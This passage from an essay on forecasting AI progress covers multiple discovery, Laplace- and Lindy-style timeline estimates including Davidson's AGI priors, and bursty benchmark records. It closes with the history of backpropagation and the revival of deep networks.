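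Clancy then asks what would happen if the first person gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2 to 3% each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. On these figures, even when all the prerequisites for a typical discovery exist, nobody else can be relied on to make it if its discoverer doesn't.

More people may be looking for major advances, however, than for typical discoveries. More research groups worked on the proteins whose structures seemed most likely to attract citations, and the most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If each idea had a 10% chance of being discovered each year, only 12% would remain undiscovered after 20 years. Clancy concludes that many people could discover an important idea if its importance can be seen beforehand. Ideas that look important only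 in retrospect are more easily missed, because few people are trying to find them.

This distinction matters for AI because small experiments can miss methods that help mainly at large scale. Such a method could arrive long after its prerequisites, even when many researchers are working in the field.

Even if an advance has a 10% chance of happening each year once its prerequisites exist, its date is very uncertain. For the advance to be likely within a year or so of the last prerequisite, the yearly chance has to be several times higher, which probably requires many well-equipped groups working on the same recognised problem.

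### Estimating the delay without the discoverer

The counterfactual delay of an advance is how much later it would have come without the people who made it. It is the best measure of how far prerequisites set the date, since the shorter the delay, the less the discoverer mattered. The delay can be estimated from a multiple, a discovery that two or more people made independently, because the second person's date is roughly when the discovery would have happened without the first. By this measure, the telephone patent would have come a few hours later without Bell.

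The gap between two independent discoveries depends on which dates one compares. Charles Darwin wrote an essay on natural selection in 1844 but didn't publish it, and Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858. Their written accounts are 14 years apart, but there was no gap in publication because their friends presented both men's work at the same meeting. Neither figure measures how long Wallace would have taken to persuade other biologists without *On the Origin of Species*.

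A more serious problem is that long gaps rarely occur, because most other people stop looking for a discovery once it is public. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a second person would make a given discovery, and news of the first discovery takes a year to spread. Only about 3% of discoveries will become multiples, with an average gap of about six months. A historian who studied those cases would estimate a delay of six months, but the average would be 33 years if news of the first discovery didn't stop the search. The main exceptions are discoveries that other people didn't hear about. Henry Cavendish left many of his unpublished, and later scientists made them again.

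The gap can also overstate how much longer the advance would have taken without the first discoverer. Someone a month away from a result may drop it on hearing that a competitor has succeeded, and the second discoverer on record is then a slower or less well-informed person.

Short gaps are especially misleading when the discoverers read the same literature. If two groups take the same small step a month apart after reading the same paper, losing either group would have made little difference. But the gap doesn't show what would have happened if that paper, which may have contained the difficult step, had not been written. This is one problem with treating the nearly simultaneous work on attention by Dzmitry Bahdanau's and Alex Graves's groups in 2014 as proof that the date of the advance was fixed.

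Scientific communities that lose contact with each other provide a better test. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the opposing side fell by 85%, and in work that Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the topics of the two sides' papers became less similar. If prerequisites had fully determined what came next, both sides should have kept working on much the same topics. Soviet and American mathematicians had longer to diverge during the Cold War. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Still, Clancy notes that the influx of Soviet work had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of American mathematics. The most important ideas may have crossed the border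 anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

The gap between discoverers also depends on how loosely people define "the same discovery". Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both appear on lists of multiples for the integrated circuit, a set of electronic components on a single piece of material. Kilby's first version used separate wires to connect the parts, while Noyce's had the connections on the chip itself, which made it much more suitable for mass production. Noyce was a few months behind Kilby if the discovery is putting a circuit on one chip. But if it is a circuit that factories can make cheaply, Kilby hadn't made it yet, and the gap between them is little evidence of how much later it would have come without Noyce.

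Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in The Technium that inventions such as the laser and the transistor were inevitable at roughly the time they appeared, but that their specific designs were not. A forecaster can ignore the details of a design if any other design would have had much the same consequences. In AI, however, those details may determine whether an advance is major, since two designs that do the same job in a small experiment can differ greatly in how much they gain from more compute. The details also matter when dating the separate inventions of backpropagation, because historians who disagree about what counts as backpropagation will also disagree about who invented it and when.

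## The view that advances arrive at random but at a measurable rate

Simonton thought chance explained most of the pattern in multiple independent discoveries, but chance events can happen at a steady rate. Some forecasters therefore try to estimate the probability that an advance of a given size will arrive within a given period.

A forecaster who knows the rate can calculate this probability with the Poisson formula, but the rate is hard to estimate. A physicist can count millions of radioactive decays, while AI has had perhaps five or ten major advances, depending on whose list one uses. Forecasters have no past cases to count for an event that has never happened.

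### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumed beforehand that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After N trials that all went the same way, the probability that the next one goes the other way is then 1/(N + 2), the same as if the person had started with two extra observations, one of each kind, and used the observed frequency.

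Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

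65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The rule gives absurd results for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. These figures also depend on the unit of time. The chance of at least one success in the first n trials is n/(n + 1), so the ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. But the length of a trial has no effect on the work researchers would do in those ten years.

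The unit of time matters much less after a long run of failures. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is still 20%. But counting something other than time matters a great deal. Davidson got 71% when he counted each year of one researcher's work as a trial. By Laplace's formula, that result implies researchers would do about two and a half times as much work in those 16 years as in the previous 64.

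### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson replaced Laplace's two imaginary observations with two numbers that a forecaster can choose. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, represents how firmly the forecaster holds that initial estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/p + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2 and v is 1. Suppose p is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. The chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the results for 10 and 0.1 were unreasonable for a problem as poorly understood as AGI, and he preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

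The answer depends far more on p, the first-trial probability, which he estimated by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. After adjusting for the failed fields that the list leaves out, he arrived at a cautious estimate of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and comparing AGI with them led him to put its yearly chance below 1/130. He described all these arguments as fairly weak and settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With v at 1, a p of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years.

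The 64 failures from 1956 to 2020 bring the yearly chance down to 1/364. The chance of another 16 failures is then

363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4%.

In this calculation, six decades without AGI reduce the yearly chance by less than a fifth. To get a much lower forecast with the same method, someone would have to have believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries. The result therefore depends less on AI's record so far than one might expect, and more on whether AGI resembles the items on Davidson's lists.

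Davidson then counted effort instead of years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He assumed that a yearly chance of 1/300 would suit a field whose research effort grew by 4.3% a year, the average for US research. Judging by the number of papers, AI research was growing at about 11%, so each year contained more trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. This gave 15%, partly because he put half the weight on counting only from a recent date. He then gave equal weight to years, researchers and compute, and set aside some initial weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18% for other inputs he found plausible.

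Trials defined by compute can arrive much faster than expected. In his lower spending scenario, the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and compute would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Based on his figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that budget would buy roughly 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 by early 2026, so about three-quarters of the compute trials that this scenario spread over 16 years took place in about six. Updating his forecast therefore requires recounting the trials as well as the years.

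### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

Some readers rejected the whole approach. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one of them argued that nobody can identify a first trial, let alone give it a sensible probability. This reader thought the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and later attempts not much more, until people meet the prerequisites and success becomes nearly inevitable. A thousand inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light for centuries without producing one.

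In reply, another commenter cited Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, and each had about the same chance of working as the last. If he had tried carbonised cotton straight after his first metal filament, it would have worked. The critic answered that the first patent on an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's, so his tests covered only the end of a much longer effort. The critic conceded that the odds might stay constant over such a short period.

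I think both are right about different periods. A constant chance is a reasonable assumption once the prerequisites exist and a bad one before then. Davidson's method allows for this by letting the forecaster choose when to start counting. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. But this comparison keeps p at 1/300 for both start dates, and a 1/300 chance in 2000 is a very different claim from a 1/300 chance in the field's first year, when there were almost no computers. Someone who thinks the prerequisites arrived late should also raise p. Davidson gets 19% with a start in 2000 and p at 1/50.

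### The Lindy rule

As the trials in Laplace's rule get shorter, the answer comes to depend only on how long people have waited and how far ahead they want to forecast. If a is the time already waited, the result is the Lindy rule:

P(wait exceeds t) = a / (a + t)

After 64 years of waiting, the chance of waiting more than another 16 years is 64/80, or 80%, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gave with yearly trials.

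Another derivation doesn't involve trials. Suppose someone starts thinking about the question at a random moment in the gap between two events, so the fraction of the gap that has passed, u, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a is the time already waited, the whole gap lasts a/u and the remaining wait is a/u - a. The remaining wait is longer than t only when u is less than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). When t equals a, this probability is one half, so the median remaining wait equals the time already waited.

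Scott Alexander gives the example of a geyser in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers passes one that, according to a sign, last erupted ten minutes ago. By the formula, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 86%. If the last eruption had been 100,000 years ago, the chance would be about one in 900 million. The time since the last eruption helps the visitor only because they don't know the eruption rate and have no other evidence about it.

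In May 2026 Alexander applied the rule to AI research in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who think AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. He lists as landmarks neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

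The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance was another nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years was 9/(9+3), or 75%, which left a 25% chance of an equal advance within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of another advance that large would reach 25% after about five years. Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs another advance of either size should see a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years. He also didn't expect a long delay between invention and use, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the large data centres now exist.

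The formula that gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Alexander uses only the early part of the distribution. That is fair when arguing against someone who is confident that a new paradigm is decades away, but the formula also supports taking a very long wait seriously.

The rule also doesn't fully support his conclusion about AGI, because at best it predicts when the next advance as large as the transformer will arrive. That advance might make models much cheaper to run, for example, without supplying whatever language models lack. If only some advances of that size would supply it, the chance of getting one that does within three years is lower than 25%.

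### Checking the figure against Alexander's list

One can check the 25% against his own list by counting the advances on it and assuming a constant rate. Four of the six items date from 2010 or later. Four in 16 years is a rate of 0.25 a year, which gives a 53% chance of at least one more within three years. If only deep learning and the transformer are large enough to count, the rate is 0.125 a year and the chance is 31%.

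Both figures are too high because they count the advance that starts the period. The 16-year period begins in 2010 only because deep learning is on the list at that date, so it would contain at least one advance no matter how low the true rate was. Only the advances after 2010 are evidence of how often advances arrive, so the last column leaves out deep learning and gives lower figures.

| Advances counted as large enough | Chance within three years, counting the one in 2010 | Chance within three years, leaving it out |
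|---|---|---|
| All four since 2010 | 53% | 43% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 31% | 17% |

Alexander's 25% falls between the two corrected figures, so his estimate is close to what his list supports even though he used the Lindy rule. The estimate depends more on which advances count as equal to the transformer than on which formula he uses. If reasoning models count, the Lindy rule gives a 60% chance of another advance that large within three years, because they were two years old.

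These constant-rate figures also treat the estimated rate as exact, though it may rest on a single event. One standard way to allow for this is to start by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely. After k events in a years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

(a / (a + t))^k

When k is 1, this has the same form as the Lindy rule. If one advance occurred in 16 years, allowing for uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of another within three years only from 17% to 16%. Over 20 years, it lowers the chance from 71% to 56%, because the true rate may be far lower than one in 16 years.

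A longer period doesn't settle the matter, because Alexander's list has nothing between 1967 and 2010. If advances came at a constant rate, only about 6% of lists with five dates would have a gap that took up as large a share of the total period. The rate may have risen, but his list also leaves out backpropagation and convolutional networks, which researchers described during those 43 years. He was listing the ancestors of today's language models, so his list gives a poor estimate of how often large advances arrived in the 1970s or 1980s.

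The Lindy rule has its own weakness, which is that it assumes people ask the question at a random moment, when in fact interest in AI varies a great deal. If most people ask about the next paradigm in the excitement after a big success, they are asking early in the gap, and the wait will tend to be longer than the rule suggests. If the number of people asking keeps growing until the next advance arrives, most of them are asking late in the gap, and the wait will tend to be shorter. Nobody has good data on which is closer to the truth.

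Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who have no model of how AI progresses. He also uses it to estimate a 22% chance that the scaling trend, which he dates from 2019, will end within two years, but admits that he doesn't know what the distribution behind that figure means for AI. He expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule predicts because the number of researchers has grown so quickly. That expectation depends on how strongly the rate of advances responds to research effort.

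### When more than one advance is needed

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knows how many insights AGI still needs, and the number makes a large difference. Suppose advances of the right size arrive at random, on average once every eight years. In five years the expected number is 0.625. The chance of at least one is 1 - e^(-0.625), or 46%. The chance of at least two also excludes the case of exactly one:

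P(at least two) = 1 - e^(-0.625) × (1 + 0.625) = 0.13

Needing a second advance therefore cuts the five-year chance from 46% to 13%.

| Advances needed | Mean wait | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 years | 5.5 years | 46% | 92% |
| Two | 16 years | 13 years | 13% | 71% |
| Three | 24 years | 21 years | 3% | 46% |

If AGI is equally likely to need one, two or three more advances, the chance that enough will arrive within five years is about 21%, and most of that comes from the possibility that one is enough. People who agree on how often advances arrive may still disagree about whether AGI is near, solely because they differ on how many are missing.

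The wait for a series of advances is easier to predict, relative to its length, than the wait for a single one, because short and long waits partly cancel out. The wait for one advance has a mean and a standard deviation of eight years, while the wait for ten has a mean of 80 years and a standard deviation of about 25. But this assumes the rate is known. If advances might come every four years or every 16 on average, the mean wait for ten could be 40 years or 160, and that fourfold uncertainty stays the same however many advances are in the series.

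The order of the work matters too. The table assumes that researchers make one advance after another. If two separate teams instead look for two particular advances at the same time, each with an average wait of eight years, the chance that both succeed within five years is 46% of 46%, or about 22%. The mean wait for both is 12 years instead of 16.

Davidson tried both arrangements. When he divided AGI into independent parts that people could work on at once, the chance of having it by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with 100. The chance rose, which seems backwards, because he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years of research fixed at about 25%. Having many parts makes success in the 1960s extremely unlikely, so more of that 25% falls in later decades. He also took into account only that at least one part was still missing in 2020, not how many were. A reader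 who thinks that several large parts are missing should put the chance lower than he did.

### Advances that come in bursts

All these calculations assume that, for a given rate, one advance doesn't affect the timing of the next. Major advances are too few to test this, but records are plentiful. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) assembled 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks from nine datasets. The datasets include the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, the quality of published protein structures, Formula 1 lap speeds and entries in programming competitions. Another comes from laboratory experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel. For AI, they used results from the website Papers with Code for 10,439 algorithms tested on 385 tasks.

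For each task, they put the attempts in order and marked every one that beat the previous best. They then counted the attempts between one record and the next and the total records at each point, and checked whether long gaps tended to follow one another. They measured gaps in attempts rather than time, so a gap of 1,000 attempts might last an afternoon in a competition or decades in materials science.

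Yin and Wang found three patterns in all nine datasets. One is that the gaps between records are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long gaps are much more common than they would be if records arrived at a constant rate. At a constant rate, about one gap in 22,000 would be more than ten times the average. The measured gaps roughly follow a power law, so the number of gaps falls much more slowly as their length increases. Most attempts therefore take place during a few long periods in which nobody sets a record.

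Records also become rarer as attempts accumulate, but not as fast as pure luck would imply. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution of quality, the chance that the nth attempt was a record would be 1/n, and going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would add about two records to the first seven or eight. If records came at a constant rate, their number would grow tenfold over the same span. The observed growth is between these two, and in the model Yin and Wang built to explain it, the number of records grows about 7.5-fold.

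The third pattern, which matters most for forecasting, is that the more attempts people have made since the last record, the more they are likely to need before the next one. In a Poisson process, the number of attempts already made would be unrelated to the number still needed.

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt replaces every component of the best existing solution, while an incremental one changes a single component and keeps the rest. Once somebody improves one component, people move on to another that nobody has improved yet, where gains are easier, so records follow in quick succession. When the easy gains run out, a long wait begins. After n attempts in total and q since the last record, the model gives approximately

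P(no record in the next w attempts) = n/(n + w) × q/(q + w)

The second factor is the Lindy rule, with attempts in place of years. Suppose people have made 100 attempts at a task. The chance of a new record in the next 10 attempts is 55% if the last record came 10 attempts ago, and 24% if it came 50 attempts ago. Alexander defended his rule of thumb on grounds of ignorance, but it is close to what a model fitted to real records predicts.

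Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain part of this more simply. Suppose each task had its own constant rate of new records, with some tasks much easier than others. In the pooled data, a long gap would be a sign of a difficult task, so more long gaps would tend to follow, even though no record affected the next. This can't be the full explanation, because the total number of records would then grow in proportion to the number of attempts, and it grows more slowly. But a forecaster can use the time since the last record without knowing which explanation is right.

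Correlations between benchmark records make short forecasts easier and long ones harder. How recently the last record fell helps predict whether another will fall in the next few attempts. Over many attempts, though, clusters of records and long gaps don't average out as they would at a constant rate. In a Poisson process with 100 expected records, the standard deviation is 10, and the relative error keeps shrinking as the expected number grows. In Yin and Wang's data, the spread grows roughly in proportion to the average, so the relative error stays about the same. Two tasks in the same field with the same history so far can therefore end up with very different numbers of records.

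The rate also depends on how much researchers share with each other. In one series of programming competitions, entrants set about 2.3 times as many records in the same amount of time when they could copy and modify the leading solution as when they could not. Yin and Wang expect a similar difference in AI between developers who publish their methods and those who keep them secret. A rate estimated when the leading laboratories published most of their work may therefore be too high for a period when they don't.

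### Can records stand for major advances?

Record counts are of limited use for predicting major advances, because every record counts the same whatever its size. An algorithm that raises a score from 91.2% to 91.3% sets one record, and so does one that halves the error. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score, so a long wait for a new record may mean only that there is little left to gain. The AI data are also sparse, with an average of 27 algorithms per task, and 85% of the attempts in the study come from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions. Papers with Code mostly collected published results, so the count leaves out many failures that nobody wrote up.

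In Yin and Wang's model, incremental changes produce nearly all the records. A major advance is closer to a successful radical attempt. Unlike incremental changes, each radical attempt is independent of the last, so successes accumulate only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each 1% increase in the total number of attempts therefore brings roughly the same chance of a radical success, which is what Davidson assumed for researcher-years. If the total grows by a steady percentage each year, radical successes arrive at a constant average rate, even though the other records come in bursts.

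That would help forecasters who count major advances and use the Poisson formula, but it follows from how Yin and Wang defined a radical attempt, and they didn't measure radical successes separately in the AI data. Their data also can't separate one large advance from the many small ones that build on it. When the transformer spread from translation to other tasks, researchers used it to set new records on one benchmark after another. In a count of records, this would look like a burst of progress, with no sign that most of it came from a single method.

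## Backpropagation and convolutional networks, 1960 to 2012

Counting major advances requires dating each one, and backpropagation has at least half a dozen possible dates. Engineers, mathematicians and psychologists worked it out separately between 1960 and 1986, and many researchers then lost interest in it for much of the next two decades. Convolutional networks took even longer to go from the first design to the result that won over computer vision researchers. This section covers both because convolutional networks became useful only once people trained them with backpropagation.

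### How backpropagation saves work

The obvious way to find the gradient is to change each weight slightly in turn, run the network again and measure how the error changes. With n weights, this takes n + 1 runs, one for the unchanged network and one for each weight. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) identify the number of runs as the main obstacle to this method, because neural networks can be trained with slightly inaccurate gradients, but millions of extra runs take too much computation.

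Backpropagation avoids the extra runs by reusing its own intermediate results. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) and one output unit, and leave out the non-linear step that real units apply. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by the weight w1 to get h, and the output unit multiplies h by the weight w2 to get y. If x is 1, w1 is 2 and w2 is 3, then h is 2 and y is 6. Suppose the right answer is 5 and the error is half the squared difference, or 0.5. Working back from the output, the rates at which the error changes are

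for y: 6 - 5 = 1

for w2: 1 × h = 2

for h: 1 × w2 = 3

for w1: 3 × x = 3

The nudging method gives the same result, since raising w1 by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.03. But backpropagation found the figure for w1 by multiplying a number already calculated, without a second run. In a larger network, the rate for each unit is a sum over all the units it feeds into.

*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012), whose title uses the mathematicians' name for the general technique, shows that for a calculation made only of additions and multiplications, the gradient takes at most three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself, however many weights there are. In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs took three days to train a network with about 9,760 weights. With the nudging method, each gradient would have needed 9,761 runs of the network instead of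 the equivalent of three, and the training would have taken about 27 years.

Backpropagation requires the computer to store the intermediate results of the forward run, which was a burden when memory was scarce. It also requires units that respond smoothly to their inputs. Almost everyone who built neural networks in the 1960s instead used units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Such a unit has a slope of zero everywhere else, so no error signal can pass back through it.

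### Rockets, rounding errors and Freud

In the early 1960s, control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson looked for the best settings for processes with many stages, such as steering a rocket throughout its flight. Each setting affects the rocket's position at the next moment, and so on until the end, when the engineers can measure how far it missed. The engineers worked backwards from the miss to find how much each setting had contributed. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the method using only the chain rule. This method is very nearly backpropagation, with layers in place of moments and weights in place of settings. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, considers these methods already efficient, although they made no special allowance for networks in which most pairs of units have no connection.

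The essay *backstory of backpropagation* claims that control theory leads almost inevitably to the method, yet nobody working on neural networks in the 1960s adopted it from that field. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but he meant a set of rules of thumb for guessing what the hidden units should have done. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff came closer by training a single unit with gradient descent, but they then spent years failing to train two layers because their hidden units had sharp thresholds. Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

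The essay's first explanation for this failure is bad luck. Another is that researchers believed real neurons either fire or don't, and many thought of a network as a logic circuit, which doesn't use values between 0 and 1. Others distrusted gradient descent because it can get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change would improve even though much better ones exist. These explanations are guesses, but several describe mistaken beliefs rather than missing tools, and nobody could have predicted from hardware trends when researchers would give those beliefs up.

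In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, found the general method while studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations. His master's thesis, written in Finnish, covered any network of calculations and included computer code. But he didn't present the method as a way to compute gradients efficiently or mention neural networks, and he published only part of the thesis in English, in 1976. Griewank reports that the work drew little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

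Other people kept finding the same method. Griewank lists inventors in chemical engineering, circuit design and the automatic generation of computer code. He reinvented it himself in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient had to take much more computation than the function itself.

Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, was apparently the first to develop the method with neural networks in mind, in about 1971. By his own account, he did so by translating Sigmund Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy into equations. His thesis committee was sceptical. It included Larry Ho, who had written a textbook with Bryson that contained the control-theory version of the method. Werbos then looked for a patron. Stephen Grossberg, a leading theorist of neural networks, told him the work was either wrong or already done. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, said everybody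 knew neurons produced only ones and zeros. When Werbos wrote up a simplified version, the committee agreed that it would work but called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

He got the degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a statistical model of nationalism. The method first appeared in print as a command in the manual for MIT statistical software. A 1978 journal article advertised it, but the appendix explaining it was left out because of the page limit. He described an application to neural networks in 1981.

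Most of this comes from an interview Werbos gave in 1993, when he had a claim to defend, but Minsky supports part of it. In 1991 he remembered Werbos's idea and still thought little of it because, he said, it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. So by the mid-1970s several of the best-placed people in the field had heard of backpropagation and turned it down. This does not fit very well with the simpler views of discovery, that an advance comes once someone has the insight or once its prerequisites exist. Werbos had already had the insight, and the mathematical prerequisites were about a decade old.

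### From 1982 to the famous paper

The psychologist David Rumelhart became interested in neural networks at a conference in 1979. He and his colleagues at San Diego set aside six months to read everything they could find about them. He knew Widrow's rule for training one layer and wondered how to extend it to several. He treated each unit as if it were linear, worked out the corrections, and then put smooth units back in. He had arrived at gradient descent without intending to, and by 1982 he had backpropagation.

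Rumelhart's colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him backpropagation wouldn't work. Hinton argued that if all the weights start equal, the hidden units will receive the same corrections and stay identical. Random starting weights solve that problem. Hinton then objected that the method would get stuck in local minima. He tried to reproduce an obscure effect with it, failed, and lost interest. He preferred Boltzmann machines, networks with random on-off units that he and Terrence Sejnowski had recently devised. Rumelhart didn't push the method either. At a meeting in 1983 he had slides ready for a talk on backpropagation but gave a different one.

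Sejnowski tried it that year and found it about ten times as fast as a Boltzmann machine. Hinton held out until he had spent over a year failing to make Boltzmann machines work well. He then asked his group of about ten students for a volunteer to program backpropagation, and they all refused, because real neurons can't send each other precise numbers. He wrote the program himself in a weekend. His first test was to encode eight patterns in three hidden units. He nearly gave up again when the weights didn't form the binary code he expected, but then he noticed that the error was zero.

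Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. The task doesn't specify what hidden units should do, so the learning procedure has to determine this (Rumelhart 1986). In perceptrons, people had fixed the connections to the intermediate units by hand, so those units never learned to represent anything. The 1986 paper included experiments in which hidden units learned useful representations.

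### Who knew of whom

Rumelhart said he had no idea that Werbos had worked on the method. But by the time he and his co-authors published, they knew that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered variants. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (2018), a commentary that shares their paper's title, quotes their acknowledgement of this. Parker, in the United States, and LeCun, in France, had both described their versions in 1985.

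The argument over credit intensified after Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Jürgen Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique that accused the prize-givers of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions and Hinton of not citing them. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors had not known the history. He did claim credit for clearly demonstrating that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as calling the earlier versions "mainly independent inventions" and saying that he had received too much credit.

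Schmidhuber directs a laboratory that competed with Hinton's, and he warns readers that his survey may favour his own group's work. Other historians mostly confirm his facts on backpropagation, however. Griewank also finds the general method in Linnainmaa's thesis, though he credits Gerardi Ostrowski with using it in chemical engineering about five years earlier. *backstory of backpropagation* accepts that Linnainmaa came before Werbos, but notes that almost nobody cited the thesis before the 2010s. It names Werbos as the originator because neural network researchers took up his work after 1982. His work probably didn't lead to the 1986 paper, though, since Rumelhart didn't know of Werbos.

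For forecasting, the pattern of dates matters more than who was first. Control engineers had most of the method by 1962, but nobody applied it to neural networks for roughly a decade. Between 1981 and 1986, Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all did so. Without Rumelhart's group, somebody else would probably have spread the method within a few years, because at least two other people had it. No such substitutes existed in the 1960s. Interest in neural networks was reviving in the early 1980s, and the number of people looking for a way to train hidden layers may explain the cluster of work in that decade better than any new mathematics.

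Faster computers are another possible explanation, and LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, calls the history of neural networks inextricable from hardware. In Rosenblatt's machine, motors turned the resistors that served as weights. But a convincing small demonstration didn't need the computers of 1985. The network in Hinton's test with eight patterns had 48 connections, so computing one gradient took about 144 multiplications for each pattern. A thousand passes over the eight patterns would take about 1.2 million multiplications, or about 12 seconds on a large scientific computer of the early 1960s, which could do something like 100,000 a second. Even 100,000 passes would have taken under 20 minutes. Computer time was expensive and a researcher would have needed many attempts, but the hardware for a toy demonstration existed two decades before anyone published one that attracted much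 notice.

### Why researchers lost interest

The 1986 paper prompted enthusiasm that faded within about ten years. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 university course that presented neural networks as a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin and have a more elegant mathematical theory.

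There were good technical reasons. Adding hidden layers should have let a network build complicated patterns out of simpler ones, but by the late 1980s additional layers often brought no benefit. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, one of Schmidhuber's students, explained why. Backpropagation multiplies one slope for every layer it crosses. The smooth units then in use had a slope of at most 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, the signal that reaches a layer ten steps back is at most

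0.25^10 ≈ 0.000001

of its original size. The early layers hardly learn. With large weights, the product can explode instead. Schmidhuber adds that practitioners took comfort from a theorem that a single layer with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function. The theorem says nothing about how many units that takes or whether training will find the right weights.

Data was also scarce. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalls that neural networks suited few applications because they needed so much data, which was expensive before the internet. He describes the following years as a "black period" in which other researchers mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. The method still had some commercial success during this time. Understanding AI quotes an estimate that LeCun's networks at one point read more than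 10% of cheques deposited in the United States. But they did poorly on larger and more complicated images, and most researchers reasonably concluded that the approach had reached its limit.

### What brought deep networks back

Accounts usually date the revival to 2006, when Hinton and colleagues found a way to train networks with many layers. They trained the first layer on its own, using data without labels, to capture regularities in the input. They then fixed its weights and used its outputs as the data for the second layer, and so on up the stack. They added labels only at the end, when they ran backpropagation through the whole network. This layer-by-layer pretraining gave backpropagation a good starting point, so the weak signal in the early layers mattered less. The method had precedents. Schmidhuber dates the first stack of this general kind to 1987, and also counts his own recurrent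 version from 1991.

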